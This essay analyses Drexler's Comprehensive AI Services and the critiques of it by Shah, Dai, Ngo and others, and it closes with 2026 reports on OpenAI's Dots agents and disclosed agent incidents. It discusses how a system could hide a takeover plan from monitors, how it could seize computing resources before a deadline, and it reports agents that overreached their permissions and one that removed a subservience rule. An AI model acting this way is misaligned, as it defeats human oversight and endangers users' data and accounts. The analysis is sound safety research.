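None of these team results involves the collection of separately trained specialists that Drexler originally expected. Kim and colleagues built their teams from copies of a general language model, so they tested whether dividing work among generalists helps.

By Shah's definition, a copy is a service if its assignment, resources and time are bounded. The agents also exchange messages that developers can read, as in a modular system. But each agent is an integrated system with all the model's abilities, so one assigned to read financial filings can also write software and give medical advice. Developers can limit what information and tools it receives, but they cannot easily limit the knowledge already in the model. Companies have therefore combined Shah's integrated systems with Drexler's division of labor, and have lost some of the control over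 information that Drexler wanted.

Copies also make poor critics of one another, which is a problem for Drexler's plan to have diverse systems check each other's work. In 2023 he thought developers could make language models diverse enough by training and instructing them differently. Different training changes the model itself, but a copy given only new instructions probably keeps many of the original's blind spots. A company could instead use a competitor's model, which should be a more independent critic, although competing models are trained on much of the same text.

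## Would bounded services stay free of long-term goals?

Even a service built from a general-purpose model could be safe if it had no goals beyond its current job. Drexler argues that it would have none. Suppose a system has an hour to translate a contract. Acquiring more computers for next year or making sure that nobody can ever switch it off would take time away from the translation without improving it. Drexler concludes that convergent instrumental subgoals like these offer "no net benefit" when a task is limited in scope and duration.

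Drexler extends this to running the whole collection. Systems with bounded goals can also ask clients what they need, choose systems for a job, supply computing power, check quality and install upgrades, because each of these tasks ends. But he accepts that the collection as a whole will show something like the dangerous subgoals. People scrap software that fails and keep software that works, so the systems that survive tend not to disrupt their own operation. Competition also drives companies to improve their technology and gain resources. Drexler calls these tendencies tropisms, a biological term for movements such as a plant's growth toward light. The world economy already has them, and he thinks it would be a mistake to conclude from them that a collection of services has a will.

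In an email to Shah, Drexler wrote that flexible optimization usually constrains what a system does, though many people habitually treated it as the problem. Shah agreed that optimization had this effect in machine learning at the time. But he thought the classic fears about AI concerned the kind of optimization people show when they enter an unfamiliar field and quickly do well in it, which he did not claim to understand.

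One commenter on Shah's post asked whether AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for playing Go, would eventually break out into the physical world to get more computing power if DeepMind kept training it. The commenter thought it could become vastly superhuman at Go without doing so, then asked how much less bounded a task could be before a system stopped focusing on it.

### Planning after training ends

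Drexler separates learning from competence, so developers can release a tested system that no longer changes. Shah objected that this does not address the usual worry, because a system may learn or plan while people are using it. Some systems continue training after release, and others have learned how to learn, so they pick up new tasks in use. Even an ordinary reinforcement learning system could run its own planning process if it had external memory, such as a file it can write to and read later. A system can also plan when its code is fixed. A chess program, for example, runs the same code in every game but searches for moves in positions its developers never tested.

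In 2019, Shah still found some reassurance in the idea that an AI system would need practice to break out of its constraints. Donald Hobson, another commenter, argued that any barrier around an AI system is full of holes that its designers don't know about. Shah replied that a system would have to try breaking out several times before it became good at it, and that training would discourage the early attempts because they would fail and not help with the task. Hobson answered that people can spot a promising plan and succeed with it on the first try, and that an algorithm without this ability would not be very intelligent or useful.

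Two years later, Shah's view was much closer to Hobson's. He still thought that a system must learn about a field before it can act competently there, but he no longer expected developers to notice. In his example, a system that aims to take over the world makes a plan, reads textbooks on the subjects involved, and acts only when it is confident that the plan will succeed. It makes no failed attempts that training could discourage, and people monitoring it may only see it reading textbooks.

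Shah linked this to inner optimizers, trained models that themselves search for ways to reach a goal. Training selects a model for its results, and a model with the wrong goal can produce the desired results as long as doing so serves that goal. A developer could therefore train a model on a bounded objective and still get one with an unbounded goal. Drexler's argument about the overhead of extra planning would not rule this out unless that planning noticeably lowered the model's score.

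The example shows how a system with a dangerous goal could avoid detection, but it doesn't explain how training on bounded tasks would produce that goal. Shah was unsure how much he and Drexler disagreed about this. After exchanging emails with Drexler, he wrote that it was reasonable to expect even opaque, integrated systems to specialize in bounded tasks and not search broadly for long-term plans. He still worried about inner optimizers and did not know what Drexler thought of them.

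Drexler does consider opaque systems that may have learned unknown goals. He proposes having them compete to produce a "learning kernel", a compact program that can learn many different tasks. Developers would return to saved earlier versions of the systems and reward whichever produced the kernel with the shortest description, measured in bits. Any fact about the world that the kernel doesn't need would make it longer, so the competition would remove it. A kernel that contains no information about people can hardly plan against them. But a translator or a personal assistant needs a great deal of that information and would have to acquire it in later training, when it could acquire an unwanted goal too.

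### Joining a planner to an executor

Wei Dai asked why someone couldn't connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, give both internet access, and have an AGI agent. His challenge applies even if neither service has a hidden goal. Shah had offered this combination as a safe example. One service would think for an hour and produce a plan, and the other would perform the next step of a plan in progress. Both are bounded, and together they can handle almost any task, but Shah claimed that the pair would have no convergent instrumental subgoals.

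Dai asked what would happen if somebody told the planner to cure cancer. Limiting it to an hour of thinking would not prevent it from producing a plan that causes human extinction and deceives anyone who might interfere. A person who read the plan could reject it, but somebody in a hurry might remove the features that make plans readable and have the planner write directly for the machine that executes them.

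Shah conceded that he had "definitely said the wrong thing". The dangerous subgoals would still exist, but as part of the plan rather than as goals of the service that wrote it. He felt this made them easier to deal with, though he had trouble explaining why. Developers could instruct the planner to interpret requests pragmatically instead of literally. They could also read the plan or check it against a model of human approval, which might become standard practice if it was easy enough. The kind of AGI agent Drexler described would be too opaque for anyone to find a plan inside it, and it would resist changes to its goal. Shah agreed that the difference did "not clearly solve any major problem".

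Drexler's report suggests another answer, that nobody should ask one system to cure cancer. It divides medical research into developing techniques, running experiments, modeling biology, allocating money and treating patients, with ethics rules and regulators overseeing the riskier parts. People who need a cure have no obvious reason to hand all this to a single planner. This is sensible advice, but it makes safety depend on how people choose to divide the work, and limiting the planner to an hour contributes very little.

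Peter McCluskey, who also commented on the post, thought Drexler would consider such a planner too dangerous for general use. In McCluskey's reading, senior decision makers would have strategic planning services and would probably restrict access to them. That requires relatively responsible organizations to develop these services well before anyone else. McCluskey found this plausible, but called it one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis.

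### Time for unopposed preparation

Section 32 of Drexler's report describes how those organizations would use their lead to prepare defenses. Some AI systems would devise attacks and others defenses, in simulations that make the attackers' technology unrealistically good but give the defenders far greater resources. The organizations would then build the winning defenses, along with surveillance to detect physical threats, before any hostile superintelligent agent appeared. Drexler calls this "unopposed preparation". An agent that arrived afterward might be extremely intelligent but would have no great advantage over the systems already guarding against it.

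Dai did not see how there would be enough time to prepare defenses before someone built an AGI agent. Drexler argues that powerful services *can* come before AGI agents, but that would be true even if they came only a week before. Anyone who hoped to take over the world would also have a strong motive to build an agent before the defenses were ready. Shah guessed Drexler would reply that an agent could not take over, because it would be little more capable than the services around it. Dai answered that Drexler would then not need a special defense against agents, since ordinary police and military work would be enough.

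The delay therefore depends on agents being hard to build. Drexler writes that they require "conceptual breakthroughs" that services do not. Dai asked why those breakthroughs should take longer than all the others a complete collection of services would need. Shah pointed to the limits of existing techniques and to the way people do engineering. They build parts they can understand and predict, then put them together, and this approach suits services better than it suits very long-term planning. But he also described a plausible way for the delay to disappear. Developers might train a powerful system in a very complex environment where only long-term planners do well, and so produce a long-term planner without understanding how it works. He thought Drexler had paid too little attention to this possibility.

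Shah conceded that Drexler's arguments on this point would not convince everyone. In a separate discussion with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, he guessed perhaps a 5% chance of getting both powerful services and the global coordination to control later agents, though he called the number completely made up. Even so, such a low estimate is hard to reconcile with a strategy that relies on unopposed preparation.

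### Seizing resources before a deadline

Ngo wrote his own critique, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), before he read Shah's summary. In the discussion that followed, Shah said that a service could be fully rational as long as its utility function was bounded. Ngo asked what such a service would do if it could seize extra resources to meet its bounded goal. If it didn't seize them, it would not be maximizing its utility function, and if it did, it would not be safe.

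Shah said that a bounded service would seize resources if it could, but he hoped it would not have time to acquire and use large amounts of them. He was thinking of a deadline, not a limit on how well the service could do the job.

A deadline gives less protection against a service seizing resources as jobs become longer and as systems become better at acquiring resources quickly. Suppose a service has time *T* left and can spend time *s*, during which it does no useful work, taking over other computers that would let it work *k* times as fast. It gets more done by seizing the computers if *k*(*T* − *s*) is greater than *T*, or equivalently if *s* is less than *T*(1 − 1/*k*). With an hour left and a threefold speedup, the service gains if the takeover requires less than 40 minutes. With a week left and the same speedup, it gains even if the takeover requires four and a half days. A penalty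 for side effects could outweigh the gain, so Drexler's safety case needs that penalty as well as the deadline.

Ngo expected some jobs to be very long. Something has to combine the services, and an overseer that carries out and monitors complex plans might need training episodes of almost any length. It would also need a broad understanding of the world, and if it had its own goal, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal. Shah thought Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too. Shah and Ngo agreed that the dispute then depends on whether such work can be divided into parts without losing too much performance.

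### Who makes the strategic decisions

Drexler expects people to keep the longest-term choices for themselves. In section 27, he grants that competition will push them to hand decisions to AI where speed is critical, as in missile defense and financial trading. In strategy, quality matters more than speed. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest several excellent options, and a person under pressure can pick one quickly. A strategy developed slowly can also include rapid responses. The United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and that strategy provides for an overwhelming counterstrike at short notice. Leaders would therefore gain little and take on more risk by giving up their authority.

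Ngo doubted that AI services in business would stay free of long-term goals. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI system's advice or another's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive. It may then combine the systems and give them an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

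Shah compared the executive's position to his own use of Google Maps. He nearly always followed its directions, but checked that they weren't sending him down a closed road. He expected people to remain involved in nearly all important decisions at least until AI had helped solve problems such as climate change and global poverty. A quick check by a person, perhaps with help from other services, would not slow a company down much. Ngo replied that this amounts to an AI system running the company while a person stands ready to stop it. The two descriptions are similar, so the practical question is whether the person would notice a bad decision in time. Drexler's argument shows that leaders can keep their authority without losing much, but it doesn't show that they will use it carefully.

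### What AI agents do in 2026

AI products now routinely do the planning that worried Shah. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, trying some approaches and dropping others. They do this after training, so freezing them doesn't stop them from planning. METR also found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete long tasks, which suggests that longer plans are easier to build than Shah guessed in 2019. This evidence supports the premise of his objection, but planning for many hours to produce what somebody asked for doesn't by itself give a model a long-term goal.

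Companies have also joined planners to executors, as Dai expected. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and in December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that a Dot can, on its own initiative, browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts its user connects. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* adds that each Dot has its own cloud computer. That computer could serve as the external memory in Shah's objection. Each errand is bounded, but a Dot's work as a whole has no deadline because the agent is always on.

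Dots partly resemble Drexler's collection of services, because OpenAI routes different tasks to different models to save computing power. However, Drexler expected cost pressure to remove abilities a job does not need, so that an efficient translation system "will never plan a vehicle path". OpenAI has cut costs while still using general-purpose models. The design of Dots shows that customers want broad agents that act for them, but it is not evidence that the agents misbehave or have their own goals.

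Most of the other evidence of misbehavior concerns overreach, in which an agent exceeds its permissions to finish an assigned task. A long-term goal would be one the agent pursued across tasks or after its work was done. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the latest four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these four as critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. Shah's point that people can inspect plans is less reassuring if nobody inspects them in time.

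These cases show that agents overreach, but not how often, because OpenAI did not publish them as a share of all its agents' work. They are much weaker evidence of long-term goals, because an agent that gains access to a system to finish an assignment may look just like one that wants the access for later. In the most suggestive case, reported in Forlini (2026), *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". That could be a step toward independence, but the agent might also have removed the rule because it was in the way of a task.
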